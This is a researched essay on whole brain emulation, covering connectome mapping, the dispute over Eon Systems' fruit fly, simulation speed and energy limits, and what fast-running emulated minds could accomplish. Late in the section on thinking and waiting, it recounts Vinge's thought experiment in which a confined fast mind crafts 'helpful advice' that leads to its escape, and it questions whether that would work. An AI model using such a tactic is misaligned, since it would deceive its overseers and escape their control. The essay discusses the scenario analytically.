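# Emulated minds run fast and in many copies: what they could do, and what becomes of agency

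## What a brain emulation is and what can be done with one

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would, for the same reasons. An emulation of a human brain would amount to a person's mind running as software. Nobody has built a whole brain emulation. In March 2026 a company claimed to have emulated a fruit fly's brain, but most neuroscientists who have commented reject the claim. The idea interests economists and philosophers as well as neuroscientists, because a computer's operator could speed up, copy and store an emulated mind, which nobody can do to a living person.

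The usual plan for making an emulation destroys the brain being copied. Researchers first record from living animals to learn how neurons respond to their inputs. They then fix a brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section under a microscope. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Modellers give every neuron an equation for how it responds to input, then connect the model to a robotic or simulated body that supplies sensory input and carries out movements.

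*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, though the two words are often used as synonyms. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

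Choosing the level of detail for a brain emulation is hard. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* draws a comparison with a program that emulates the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. The program recreates the machine's instruction set and timing, and the old software runs on it unchanged. Engineers know that this level of detail is enough because engineers designed the machine. The brain was not designed, and nobody yet knows which of its details an emulator could leave out. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore set only minimum requirements. A "minimal brain emulation" has to meet requirements on features such as wiring, cell types, plasticity (the way connections change with use) and chemical signalling, and a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets these requirements is a candidate emulation,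 and its faithfulness has to be measured separately.

### What software allows

A running emulation would consist of a program and a very large set of numbers that record the state of the modelled brain at that instant, such as the strength of each connection and the charge on each neuron. An operator could do to it what operators do to other programs:

- Change its speed. The hardware works through more or fewer steps of the model per second. The speed-up is the number of seconds of mental life that pass in one second of clock time. At 1,000x, an emulation would live through almost seventeen minutes of subjective time (time as its own mental processing counts it) in one second.
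- Save it. The operator writes the numbers to storage. If the purpose is to guard against loss, the saved state is a backup.
- Restore it. The operator loads a saved state and starts the emulation from there, as many times as desired. The restored mind remembers nothing that happened after the save.
- Copy it. The operator starts the same saved state on a second machine. The two copies then run separately, and they begin to differ as soon as their inputs do.
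- Delete it. Erasing a running emulation leaves its saved states and its other copies untouched, unless the operator erases those too.

No file operation can merge two copies that have had different experiences into one mind with the memories and skills of both. Two versions of a text merge fairly easily because a line in one place seldom depends on a line in another. A brain spreads each memory over many connections that also serve other memories, so averaging the numbers that describe the two copies' connections could damage the memories of both. Merging two minds would require knowing what the differences between them mean, and we lack that knowledge. Editing a mind, say to remove a phobia, is difficult for the same reason.

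Almost all arguments about what emulations could do assume that the emulation works, meaning that it behaves as the person would, even in situations the person never met, and can do the mental work the person could do. Whether it would also be conscious is an open question, which Zanichelli and colleagues leave out of their technical report along with the preservation of personality. Most claims about capability do not depend on the answer. If an emulated engineer finds a fault in a bridge design, the discovery is equally useful whether or not the engineer is conscious. Consciousness matters a great deal for other questions, such as whether a speed-up gives anyone more life, whether deletion harms anyone, and whether a person could survive by being copied.

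The economist Robin Hanson opened the modern discussion in 1994 with *If Uploads Come First*, which asked what would happen to wages once employers could copy workers. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) is an engineering roadmap that covers what to scan, in how much detail and with how much computing power. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argued that groups of related copies might come to act as a unit whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists what any mind gains from being software, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats emulation as one of several routes to minds that outperform ours. Hanson expanded his early argument into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which forecasts an emulation society.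 Holden Karnofsky brought much of this to a wider audience in *Digital People Would Be an Even Bigger Deal* (2021). These authors had no emulation to observe, so they reasoned mostly from economics, evolution and computing.

### Wiring without function

The adult fruit fly is the most complex animal whose wiring anyone has mapped completely. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections (*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, 2026). Two further maps, one of a female and one of a male, now cover both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. In mammals, only fragments of the brain have been mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest finished piece of mouse brain at one cubic millimetre. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of a brain,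 and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

Mapping is quickly getting cheaper. The cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading of a mouse connectome would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates that the whole mapping job would take about $100 million and five years, thanks to tissue that swells for easier imaging, protein barcodes that colour each neuron differently, and better tracing software.

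A wiring diagram does not determine how the neurons behave, however, and Zanichelli and colleagues see this as most of the difficulty. No method has recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts reach about 80% of a larval zebrafish brain and half the neurons of a worm, usually too slowly to catch single spikes and with the animal's head held still. Electron microscopy shows very little of the chemistry (receptors, ion channels, transmitters) that sets how strongly a synapse acts. The field also has no agreed test of success, so two groups can disagree about whether the same model works.

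For a human emulation, the lack of functional data is the worst of these. Researchers can study fixed tissue under a microscope for years, but they can record from a living human brain only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes. The builders would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, wiring and chemistry, using rules that have yet to be worked out in worms, fish and flies. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, reviewers led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick hold a similar view about models meant to track a living patient's brain, which they say are limited more by measurement than by computing power.

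In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, at 1/120th of real speed. Asimov Press reports that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real figure. They had enough computing power to simulate that many neurons but not enough measurements of the man's brain to emulate it.

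### The dispute over Eon's fly

In early March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. A flickering picture of a fly brain appears beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain what the percentage measured. He said that the scan had not covered the body, so the team could not trace the motor neurons, and that the fly could not form long-term memories.

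Two days later Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the fly works. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in a brain model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, had published with colleagues in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when the total passes a threshold. After 15 milliseconds the program reads a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts their firing into instructions such as "go forward", "turn" or "groom". Controllers that had already learned to imitate real fly movements carry out the instructions. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon's team chose by hand how firing in the brain translates into movement.

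Critics quickly objected. Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist and long-standing advocate of preserving brains for later uploading, called the video misleading. He wrote that the field lacks a catalogue of the electrical and molecular behaviour of each type of neuron and synapse, and that Eon had not supplied one. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, focused on the body model. A body model that can already walk and groom will turn almost any signal, even random noise, into fly-like behaviour, which hides the faults of the brain model. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the connectome is replaced by a script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same.

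Andregg's answer, which the essay quotes from The Verge, was that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that on such a scale Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. That seems right, because the 2024 model had already shown that wiring alone predicts a good deal about which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and the video adds little evidence for this. Shiu partly agreed, telling The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Human uploading faces a further question, raised by Carboncopies, of whether the model carries the memories of the individual whose brain was imaged. A fly walking to a banana is not evidence either way.

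### Swapping the brain

The "digital sphinx" in The Transmitter's headline shows how little a walking fly proves about the brain model connected to it. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system, which has about 300 neurons, to a simulated fly body. They then trained an artificial neural network, by trial and error, to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, despite having a worm's wiring, because the network had learned to produce the right leg movements. The Transmitter reports that Eon used the same kind of training to join the parts of its system, while Eon's own post describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. In either case, the way to check is to replace the real brain model with a scrambled one and see whether the behaviour persists.

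Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran that control in October. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from the female brain-and-cord connectome without training it. They tested 15 pathways with known functions outside the simulated body, against criteria set beforehand. Seven passed, including those for sugar taste, bitter taste and an escape response to looming objects. Some of the others failed because of things a connectome leaves out, such as direct electrical junctions between neurons. Two of the seven that passed were steering pathways, but the leg signal that met the criteria turns the simulated fly the opposite way from a real one. When connected to the simulated body, the network found 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for a rewired network. This appeared to be strong evidence that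 the measured wiring can steer an animal.

A month later Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the experiment and traced the steering to a rule the experimenters had written by hand, which slows the legs on the side where the odour is stronger. The brain model contributed one number, for how attractive the smell was. When he fixed that number, the intact network reached 23.5 of the 32 sources and a shuffled one reached 22.9. His rebuild was not exact (it reached 22.8 sources before he fixed the number, against 30.25 in the original), and both papers are preprints, so the finding is not settled, but the comparison with the number fixed is strong evidence for it.

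Muñoz Arias's own simulations give the best picture so far of what wiring alone can do. He ran the female and male fly nervous systems in simulated bodies. Sugar made the proboscis extend, and a leg joint resisted a push. The flies never managed coordinated six-legged walking, and they could stay upright in the air only when a separately trained controller flew them. In a control that bears directly on human emulation, he kept every connection in place and shuffled only the number of synapses in each. The neuron that extends the proboscis then stopped firing, or nearly did. Function therefore depends on how strong the connections are as well as where they run, and a synapse count is only a rough measure of strength.

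After the release of the male connectome, hobbyists made demos of simulated fly brains playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of the demos do not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

Forecasts for larger brains vary widely. Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Asimov Press thinks a human emulation is likely "in the next few decades". Hayworth expects a true fly upload to take years to decades and a human one many decades, perhaps centuries. The more hopeful forecasts rely on the falling price of wiring diagrams, while Hayworth bases his on how slowly laboratories learn what each type of cell does. The fly results support his approach, since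 the fly's complete wiring diagram is available and still does not produce coordinated walking. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's.

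## How fast an emulation could run and what speed costs

Once researchers had made all the measurements an emulation needs, its speed would depend on the computer. A speed-up is possible because neurons are slow compared with electronics. The best-known estimate comes from *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). According to its chapter *Scales*, neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react to their inputs, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), about ten billion times faster. A computer has to switch many times to work out what one neuron will do, so an emulation could exploit only part of that gap.

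### The millionfold estimate

Hanson compares the time a neuron takes to fire with the time a computer would take to calculate the same firing:

speed-up = time a neuron takes to fire ÷ (circuit cycles per firing × length of one cycle)

Hanson supposes that a program could calculate a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits. At 1.5 picoseconds per cycle, that takes 15 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Twenty milliseconds divided by 15 nanoseconds is about 1.3 million, which he rounds to a million. An emulation at that speed would live through a year in about half a minute.

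The figure of 10,000 cycles is a guess, which Hanson defends by noting that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. The formula also assumes enough hardware to calculate every neuron at the same time. If each circuit had to calculate a thousand neurons one after another, the speed-up would be a thousand times smaller. The speed-up depends equally on the length of a cycle. Processors in today's data centres complete roughly two billion cycles per second, so 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, and the same formula gives a speed-up of 4,000.

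Hanson bases a second calculation on signal speed. Signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres per second in nerve fibres and at about half the speed of light on circuit boards, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If the delay between neurons were the only limit, an emulation in a machine the size of a brain could run faster by that ratio, and a smaller machine could run faster still. The cautious figure, based on the fastest fibres, is again about a million. Hanson adds that these speeds depend on energy and cooling being cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using.

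### A budget for copies and speed

An operator with a fixed amount of hardware can spend it on speed or on copies. If the cost of an emulation is proportional to its speed, one emulation at 1,000x uses as much computing as a thousand at human speed. Let C be the computing power available, in operations per second, and c the computing power that one emulation uses at human speed. Then:

number of copies × speed-up = C ÷ c

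The value of c is extremely uncertain, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must include. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put it between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ operations per second. The simplest common model of a neuron, the kind used in Eon's fly, takes between 4 and 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the opening and closing of ion channels, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing the neuron into compartments, so that its branches can behave differently from its body, multiplies the number of operations again. Simulating individual atoms seems unrealistic even for a single neuron.

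Synapses usually take more computation than neurons, since a human brain has about a thousand times as many of them. Updating 100 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond, a usual time step, takes 10¹⁸ updates per second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If the average neuron fires three times a second, that takes 3 × 10¹⁴ updates per second. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven updating to reduce the work a hundredfold or more in practice, but less in dense networks with a lot of firing. The method also works poorly for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, because their state changes continuously.

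The estimates in the middle of the roadmap's range, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵, lead to very different outcomes. A cluster that performs 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second would fall within that range, at about twice the theoretical peak that Zanichelli and colleagues give for xAI's Colossus when it had 100,000 processors.

- If c is 10¹⁸, C ÷ c is 200. The cluster could run 200 emulations at human speed, 20 at 10x or one at 200x.
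- If c is 10²⁵, C ÷ c is 1/50,000. The cluster could run a single emulation, for which one subjective second would take almost 14 hours and one subjective day 137 years.

The equation leaves out memory. Two hundred copies need 200 times the memory of one, because each has its own state, while one emulation running at 200 times human speed needs no more than it would at human speed. Memory has become scarce relative to processing. Between Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and today's El Capitan in California, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold. An operator short of memory would have a reason to run fewer emulations at higher speed. But a fast emulation needs data to move quickly between chips, and that has improved even more slowly than memory. Every two years over the past two decades, processing speed has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips exchange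 data has grown 1.4-fold.

### How fast today's simulations run

Neuroscientists measure how many seconds of computing it takes to simulate one second of brain activity. Their standard benchmark is a model of the tissue beneath one square millimetre of cortex, about a millionth of a human brain by number of neurons. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran it at a record 22.7 times real speed on four Graphcore processors, machine-learning chips that place a small, fast memory beside each core. The previous record, from 2023, was 20 times real speed on a cluster of FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. Neuroscientists are aiming for 100 times because they want to study learning over days and weeks, and a simulated day still takes about an hour.

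The most detailed large simulation is of a mouse's cortex, which American and Japanese researchers ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons in 86 connected regions and models each neuron's branches as well as its body, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). That release gives no speed, but a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), reports about 32 seconds of computing per simulated second, and *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* reports no more than 32.

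The 2024 Fudan University model, whose wiring was guessed, and a larger successor both simulate the brain at human scale. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report that the calculation took about 48 minutes but not how much brain activity it covered, so readers can't work out how fast the simulation ran.

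| Network | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Hardware | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex, 2026 | 77,169 | 300 million | simplest neurons | 4 Graphcore processors | 0.044 |
| Patch of cortex, 2023 | 77,169 | 300 million | simplest neurons | 35 FPGA boards | 0.05 |
| Patch of cortex, 2023 | 77,169 | 300 million | simplest neurons | 1 graphics card | 0.27 |
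| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 to 10 million | 26 billion | many compartments per neuron | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | about 32 |
| Human scale, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | simplified neurons | 14,012 graphics processors | about 120 |
| Human scale, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | simplest neurons, fixed synapses | 18,432 LineShine nodes | not reported |

A third group, at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, is preparing a human-scale simulation on the supercomputer JUPITER. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that the group has shown that a network with the cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections can run on the machine, but does not say how fast. Even setting up a network on thousands of processors is a research problem. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes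 a method in which each process builds its own share of the connections and the tables it will use to exchange spikes with the others.

So far, only simulations of very small pieces of a brain run faster than the brain itself. If speed rose in proportion to hardware, running the Fudan model at human speed would take 1.7 million graphics processors, and running it at 1,000 times that speed would take 1.7 billion.

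The mouse simulation also allows a rough check on c. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate that it sustained 7.31 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Multiplying by 32 gives the rate needed to run the mouse cortex at real speed. A human brain has roughly 4,000 times as many synapses as the model and 9,000 times as many neurons, so at the same level of detail it would need around 10²¹ operations per second, which is within the roadmap's range and well above its low end. The scaling is crude because most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that might need less detail.

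These machines also run far below their theoretical peak speed. LineShine sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1% of the peak for the nodes in use, and Fugaku managed about 2%. A spike requires little arithmetic, but the processor has to look up thousands of synapses scattered through memory, and it spends most of its time waiting for them. At 1 or 2% efficiency, a cluster that could run 200 emulations at its theoretical peak could run only two to four. At the mouse model's level of detail, it would run a single emulation several hundred times slower than a person.

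Schöfmann and colleagues' record is about 60,000 times short of Hanson's figure, and two factors in his formula account for the whole difference. The Graphcore chips complete 1.85 billion cycles per second, about 360 times fewer than his fastest circuits would. They also used about 1.6 million cycles for every 20 milliseconds of neural activity, about 160 times the 10,000 that Hanson guessed a firing would need. Each time step took only about 8,000 cycles, which is close to his guess, but a step covers a tenth of a millisecond, so 20 milliseconds takes 200 steps. The steps have to be that short because the model's fastest connections deliver a spike within a tenth of a millisecond, and the receiving neuron has to take account of it in the next step. More hardware might reduce the cycles per step, since each core was handling about 13 neurons, but updating neurons was already the smallest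 part of the work and delivering spikes the largest.

None of these speeds is an upper limit. Hanson assumes hardware built for emulation, whereas most of these machines are general-purpose. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip, imitates neurons with analogue circuits whose voltages change about a thousand times faster than a real neuron's. But Schöfmann and colleagues note that each neuron circuit has only 256 synapses, while neurons in the benchmark average 3,880. They also note that the benchmark would need more than 2,000 of the chips. Wiring these together would bring back the problem of moving spikes between chips.

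In other ways the measurements make emulation look easier than it would be. To save memory, Feng and colleagues do not store most synapses but recreate them with a random number generator whenever a spike arrives. This works because the program drew the synapses at random and they never change. An emulation could not do this, because its synapses would have to match a particular person's and change as the person learned. The mouse model also leaves out learning and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole brain regions. The scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate hardware needs omit both too, so they would describe a mind unable to form new memories. Tangermann quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny as saying of brain-sized networks that "we can't make simulations of the brain".

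### Does cost rise in proportion to speed?

The budget equation depends on Hanson's claim that the cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He reasons that a brain works in parallel, with billions of neurons active at once. To double an emulation's speed, an operator can therefore double the number of processors and give each half as many neurons. The hardware then costs twice as much per hour, but the emulation also experiences twice as much subjective time, so a subjective hour costs the same. Hanson's "top cheap" speed is the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed.

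At low speeds the evidence supports him. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times faster. With a quarter of the brain, 16 times the nodes gave 14 times the speed, but with half the brain, the last doubling of the hardware raised the speed by only about 50%. In the small benchmark, adding processors slowed the simulation. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four processors to eight, the speed fell from 22.7x to 15.6x, and each simulated second took almost three times as much processor time. They point out that their neurons take unusually little computation, and that models with more work per neuron should benefit more from extra processors.

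The difficulty is communication. Splitting the neurons among more processors reduces the arithmetic each has to do, but more spikes then have to travel between processors. The messages are also too small to use the network efficiently. In Feng and colleagues' simulation they averaged 357 bytes, whereas a network link gets close to full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Their program therefore bundles messages that are going the same way. It also uses the delay in signals between distant parts of a brain. If a spike is not due for another 70 steps, the program can send it whenever the network is free.

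Speeding up the emulation uses up this slack. If a signal takes a millisecond to travel between two neurons in the brain, a machine running at human speed has a millisecond to deliver it. At 1,000 times human speed, the machine has one microsecond, and a single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds. At a million times human speed, it has one nanosecond, in which a signal on a circuit board travels about 15 centimetres, roughly the width of a brain.

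The larger the machine, the lower the limit on an emulation's speed, because signals take longer to cross it. A signal at half the speed of light needs 200 nanoseconds to cross a hall 30 metres wide. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across a brain in a little over a millisecond, so an emulation spread through the hall could not run faster than about 6,000 times the speed of a biological brain, even if the arithmetic took no time. Hanson calculated a speedup of a million from signal speeds because he assumed a machine the size of a brain.

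An operator who cannot gain speed by adding processors could run the existing ones at a higher clock rate, but each operation would then use more energy. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, and the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage. If the voltage had to rise in proportion to the clock rate, doubling the rate would quadruple the energy per operation and multiply the power by eight. Hanson's claim that cost rises in proportion to speed is about adding processors, so this does not refute it, but cost would rise steeply once adding processors stopped increasing speed.

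His answer on energy is to use a different kind of hardware and run it slowly. An ordinary circuit turns energy into heat each time it overwrites a bit. An adiabatic reversible circuit keeps enough information to run its calculation backwards, and it recovers most of the energy as it does so. The more slowly it runs, the less it loses, with the loss per operation roughly proportional to the clock rate f. Slow circuits take longer over each operation, however, so the operator pays more rent for the hardware. For constants a and b that depend on prices:

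cost per operation = a ÷ f + b × f

The first term is the cost of renting hardware, and the second is the cost of powering and cooling it. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which fits Hanson's forecast that emulations would spend about as much on one as on the other. Running at twice the cheapest clock rate makes each operation 25% more expensive, and running at ten times that rate makes it five times as expensive. An emulation could afford to run faster occasionally, but to stay fast it would need more processors.

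This is a good reply to the objection about energy, but it makes the communication problem worse. If the circuits are slower, an emulation needs more of them to run at the same speed, so the machine is larger and more messages have to cross it. None of the simulations in the table ran on reversible hardware, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Running an emulation faster also produces more heat. Schöfmann and colleagues measured 13 nanojoules for each spike delivered to a synapse. With 100 trillion synapses and about three spikes per neuron per second, a human brain simulated at that efficiency would draw about 4 megawatts at human speed, compared with 20 watts for a living brain. At 1,000 times human speed it would draw 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors. Even hardware as efficient as a brain would give off 20 megawatts at a million times human speed, and it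 would have to fit in little more than a litre to keep signal delays short. Hanson expects reversible hardware to use much less energy than a brain does at the same speed. He imagines cities in which cooling pipes take up half the volume, carrying ice slurry in and nearly boiling water out.

A thousandfold speed-up, which Hanson takes to be typical of working emulations, looks much more plausible than a millionfold one. In the best results that Schöfmann and colleagues list, the energy per delivered spike on the cortex benchmark has fallen about 50-fold since 2018, although the groups did not all measure the same parts of their machines. If that energy fell to a hundredth of the Graphcore run's 13 nanojoules, an emulation with the simplest neurons could run at 1,000 times human speed on about 40 megawatts, which a large data centre can supply. At a million times human speed it would still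 need 40 gigawatts, and its machine would have to be small enough for signals to arrive in time. If human emulations need as much detail as the mouse model, the first ones will probably run much more slowly than people.

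## What a faster mind can get done

If hardware improved enough for an emulation to run at 1,000 times human speed, it could do a year's work in 8.8 hours. Much smaller differences in speed would matter too. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running just 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year. Over time it would outcompete any rival with the same skills and resources.

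| Speed-up | Subjective time in one clock hour | Clock time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 66 minutes | 332 days |
| 10x | 10 hours | 37 days |
| 1,000x | 42 days | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000x | 1.1 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000x | 114 years | 32 seconds |

Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on what an emulation could do at such speeds. At 10,000x, Bostrom writes, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At 1,000,000x, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. His arithmetic is about right, since four hours at 10,000x come to 4.6 years, roughly the length of a PhD. But the emulation in his example never has to wait for anything, while most PhD students wait for equipment, for samples to grow and for a supervisor to read the draft.

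### Thinking and waiting

The computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be shared among many processors. Sotala gives his formula, now called Amdahl's law, in a discussion of hardware, but the same arithmetic applies to a job that is part thinking and part waiting. Let f be the share of the job that a person at human speed spends thinking, and s the speed-up. The thinking shrinks from f to f ÷ s, while the waiting still takes 1 − f. The job therefore finishes sooner by a factor of:

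gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

In a project with nine months of thinking and one month of waiting, the fraction of time spent thinking, f, is 0.9. At 1,000x speed, the thinking takes less than seven hours but the waiting still takes a month, so the project finishes 9.9 times as fast. The speedup can't exceed 10 however fast the mind runs, because the project always takes at least a month.

Most of the gain comes from the first increases in speed. The project finishes in a fifth of the time at 9x and in a ninth of the time at 81x. Going from 81x to 1,000x requires about twelve times as much hardware and saves three days. The operator could save money by pausing the emulation during the waits and renting out the hardware, but the project would not finish any sooner.

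Some kinds of work involve much more waiting than others. The table's figures for the share of time spent thinking are guesses, included to show how strongly the gain from speed depends on that share.

| Kind of work | What the emulation still waits for | Share of thinking | Gain at 1,000x | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | referees and colleagues at human speed | 99.9% | 500 | 1,000 |
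| Software | compilers, tests, users | 95% | 19.6 | 20 |
| Laboratory science | cells, reactions, instruments | 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| Negotiation with ordinary people | the other side | 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Mathematics needs very little from the outside world. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (*Extropy*, 1994) lists it with novel-writing as work that emulations could do even with crude artificial eyes and fingers. But a mathematician who spends even a thousandth of the time waiting on the outside world would lose about half of a thousandfold speed-up.

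Programmers depend on computers, which do not speed up when they do. At 1,000x, a one-minute compilation lasts almost 17 subjective hours and a ten-minute test run lasts a week. Programmers at that speed would probably check their code by reasoning about it and run it only when they had to. Hanson still expects programmers to be among the faster emulations, and he imagines very fast individuals or small teams spending their whole subjective lives on one piece of software. He also expects much less use of programs that can only run one step after another, because adding processors does not make them faster.

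In a laboratory, many delays come from the thing being studied. A mind running at 1,000x would wait two subjective weeks for gut bacteria that divide every 20 minutes to do so once, and a thousand subjective years for a drug trial that follows patients for a year.

The formula leaves out how much better a fast mind can prepare. In a negotiation, an emulation cannot make the other side answer sooner, so the talks take about as long as before, but at 1,000x a ten-second pause gives it almost three hours to think about a reply. Sotala expects speed to help most where decisions are urgent. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argues that nobody could safely confine a fast mind. He imagines a prisoner under house arrest, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he says, the prisoner could surely think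 of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. A captor who took one minute to reply would keep the prisoner waiting almost two years. The prisoner would get no more exchanges in a day than any other prisoner, and would learn no more about the captors from each, but could spend years preparing every message. That is a large advantage, though Vinge's example doesn't establish that it would be enough to escape.

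### Doing a larger job instead

Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same. Sotala cites computer scientist John Gustafson's 1988 reply that people who get more processors usually take on larger problems, where the part that can be split among processors grows while the rest stays constant. An emulation running at 1,000x has 83 subjective years during a month-long experiment. It could use them to analyse old results in more depth, plan the next experiment more carefully, or work on other projects.

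Thinking can also replace some of the waiting. Vinge writes that natural selection can test a design only by building it, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A fast emulation could try out far more possibilities before committing to an experiment. But it would eventually need facts that nobody had measured, such as the strength of the fly's synapses, which it could not work out from the wiring diagram however long it thought.

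How long a fast emulation has to wait also depends on the speed of the people around it. Hanson's Extropy article observes that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. The first emulations would have human-speed colleagues and manage machinery built for human speed, so running much faster might not be worth the cost. As more colleagues became emulations, whole communities could speed up together. Two emulated lawyers running at 1,000x could negotiate in eight minutes what would take ordinary lawyers more than a hundred hours.

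Managers could also speed up or slow down particular teams so that each part of a project is ready just when the next one needs it, an idea Karnofsky takes from Hanson in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. This would allow complicated plans that a single late delivery would now ruin. Hanson expects managers themselves to run fast, because they could then coordinate more tasks and supervise more people.

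Karnofsky accepts that emulations may be poor substitutes for people in jobs that need a human body or personal contact with biological humans. He thinks this would limit economic growth only slightly, since emulations could still do everything needed to produce more computers. He may be right that they could do these tasks, but how quickly they could do them is a separate question, because making a computer involves a lot of waiting.

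### A slower and larger world

The outside world seems slow to a fast emulation. An experiment that takes a day lasts 2.7 subjective years at 1,000x and 2,700 years at 1,000,000x. Milan quotes a passage in which Bostrom describes an emulation at 10,000x watching a friend drop a teacup. In Bostrom's description, the cup falls for several hours, long enough for the emulation to order a new one, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A cup dropped from one metre would actually land in just under half a second, which is an hour and a quarter at that speed rather than several hours.

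Fast emulations also experience computers as slower, so Hanson expected them to find computers less useful. A processor that runs at two billion cycles per second completes only two million per subjective second for an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed. That is about twice the clock rate of a Commodore 64, although a modern processor does far more in each cycle.

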